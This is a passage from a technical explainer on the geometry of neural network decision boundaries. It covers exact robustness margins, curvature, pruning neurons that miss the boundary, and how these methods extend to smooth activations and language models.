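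Geometry gives a clearer signal about robustness. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied two CIFAR-10 classifier architectures around 100 correctly classified test images. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also tested random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the boundary is close to an image in many directions, not just a few.

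Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from deliberately perturbed images, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. It affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did. Paiton and colleagues did not measure Betti numbers, so their results do not show whether adversarial training also changes the topology. But the examples above show that a boundary can become safer in this way without its topology changing.

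### The exact margin

The robustness margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. No smaller change can alter the predicted class. If a program has listed all the boundary's pieces, it can compute the margin exactly by finding the nearest point on each piece and taking the smallest distance. In the running example with c = 1.5, the results for the input (1, 0) are:

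| Side of the quadrilateral | Nearest point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0) | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 0) | (1.1, 0.2) | 0.224 |
| (1.5, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1.5, −0.5) to (0.75, 0) | (0.92, −0.12) | 0.139 |

The margin is 0.139. The program has to measure the distance to each segment rather than to the whole line containing it. The line through the first side passes within 0.224 of (1, 0), but its closest point lies in another region, where the network uses a different formula.

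With more than two classes, two classes can tie at a point where a third scores higher, and such a tie is not on the decision boundary. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) proves that a program searching for the boundary point nearest an input does not have to rule out these ties. Suppose the network assigns the input to class A, and the nearest point where A ties with any other class is a tie with B. If a third class C scored higher than both at that point, C would have overtaken A somewhere on the straight line from the input. A and C would then tie at a nearer point, which is a contradiction. The nearest tie involving A therefore always lies on the decision boundary. The argument requires only continuous scores and a unique winner at the input, so it also covers ReLU networks.

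For large networks, the exact margin is as hard to compute as the complexity theory problems described earlier, because it is finite only if the network has a decision boundary. In practice, programs compute upper and lower bounds on it. An adversarial example at distance 0.2 proves that the margin is at most 0.2, while a verification method may prove that no class change occurs within 0.1. The distances that Paiton and colleagues report are upper bounds from adversarial examples.

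### Flat pieces and bends

The boundary's curvature also matters for robustness. Fawzi and colleagues measured it near 1,000 images for two CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. Many of the curved directions were the same for different images, and the networks were most sensitive to changes along them.

These measurements use second derivatives. A ReLU network has no useful ones, so for an exact boundary one can instead use the angle between neighbouring pieces. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) expresses this angle using only the network's slope vectors in the two regions, without the constants in the two formulas. At the corner (0.5, 0.5) of the running example, the slope vector turns by about 143°, from (−2, −1) to (1, 2), so the quadrilateral has a sharp corner of 37°. Making this corner nearly flat would not change the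 Betti numbers.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) explain in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the decision boundary bends where a hidden neuron switches on or off, so its shape carries information about the hidden weights even if users see only the predicted class.

### Removing neurons that miss the boundary

A neuron whose bent hyperplane never meets the decision boundary does not bend the boundary. If the neuron is off along the whole boundary, it contributes nothing there, and Berzins removes it. In a network that represents the outline of a rabbit, removing such neurons reduced the two hidden layers from 50 neurons each to 25 and 19, and the number of parameters from 2,751 to 589. Some of the removed neurons were off for all the training data, while others switched on or off within the training area but away from the outline.

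A neuron that is on along the whole boundary cannot simply go, but its ReLU has no effect there. In the running example with c = 1.5, the quadrilateral lies entirely to the right of the line x = 0, so the first neuron is on all along it. Replacing ReLU(x) by x gives

x + 2 ReLU(y) + 3 ReLU(1 − x − y) − 1.5,

which has exactly the same boundary. If a layer has many such neurons, a program can merge some of them.

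Removing the neurons that are off leaves the original boundary in place, but it can create new boundary elsewhere. Take a network with one input:

F(x) = 7 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(3 − x) + 2 ReLU(x − 5).

F is zero only at x = 1, where the last neuron is off. That neuron keeps the output positive far from the boundary, and without it F is also zero at x = 7 and negative beyond. A program that prunes in this way should therefore recompute the boundary afterwards or check the network over the whole area where it will be used. List-based methods can do this for small networks like the one for the rabbit.

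### Smooth activations and language models

Most current language models use smooth activation functions and softmax attention, so they have no linear regions. Sign sequences, edge subdivision and exact counts of flat pieces do not apply to them directly. Gaines and Bi state that their results have no immediate implications for networks outside the piecewise linear family. But they mention a 2024 study that used the geometry of regions to detect toxic text with large language models, so ideas from this field can be useful for language models even without an exact list of cells.

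One could replace each smooth activation with a piecewise linear approximation and compute the boundary of the new network. Suppose that the approximate output differs from the true one by less than ε everywhere on a bounded domain, and that the true decision region keeps the same topology for all thresholds between −ε and ε. The approximate region then lies between two versions of the true region that have the same components and holes. It must have at least as many components and holes as they do, but the approximation may have created extra ones. The number of inputs is still an obstacle, because a text of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each represented by 4,000 numbers, is a point in a space with four million dimensions.

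Methods that test individual paths and loops carry over more easily, because they need only the network's predictions and gradients. Two of the six classifiers in Swaminathan and Akgün's loop experiments were vision transformers, which use attention as language models do. The definition of the robustness margin also applies to any continuous classifier. Alexandr and colleagues study it for networks built from polynomials, including a simplified form of self-attention without softmax. For these networks, a program can in principle find the exact margin by solving a system of polynomial equations. The number of solutions it must consider measures the difficulty, and this number was smaller for the simplified attention modules than for general boundaries of the same degree and dimension.

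A language model's possible inputs of a given length are a finite set of separate points, so a path between two of them passes through vectors that do not correspond to any text. Two texts can therefore lie in the same connected region even if every sequence of small edits from one to the other passes through texts with a different prediction. The distance to the boundary is a lower limit on how far an input must move to change the prediction, but the nearest text with a different prediction may be much further away.

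Exact methods are more practical for a small ReLU classifier that takes a language model's internal representation as its input, for instance to flag harmful text. If that representation has few dimensions, the algorithms for listing regions and faces still work. Gaines and Bi did this for an image classifier's last three layers, which took five numbers as input. The result is exact for the small classifier, but it does not describe which texts the language model maps to each region.
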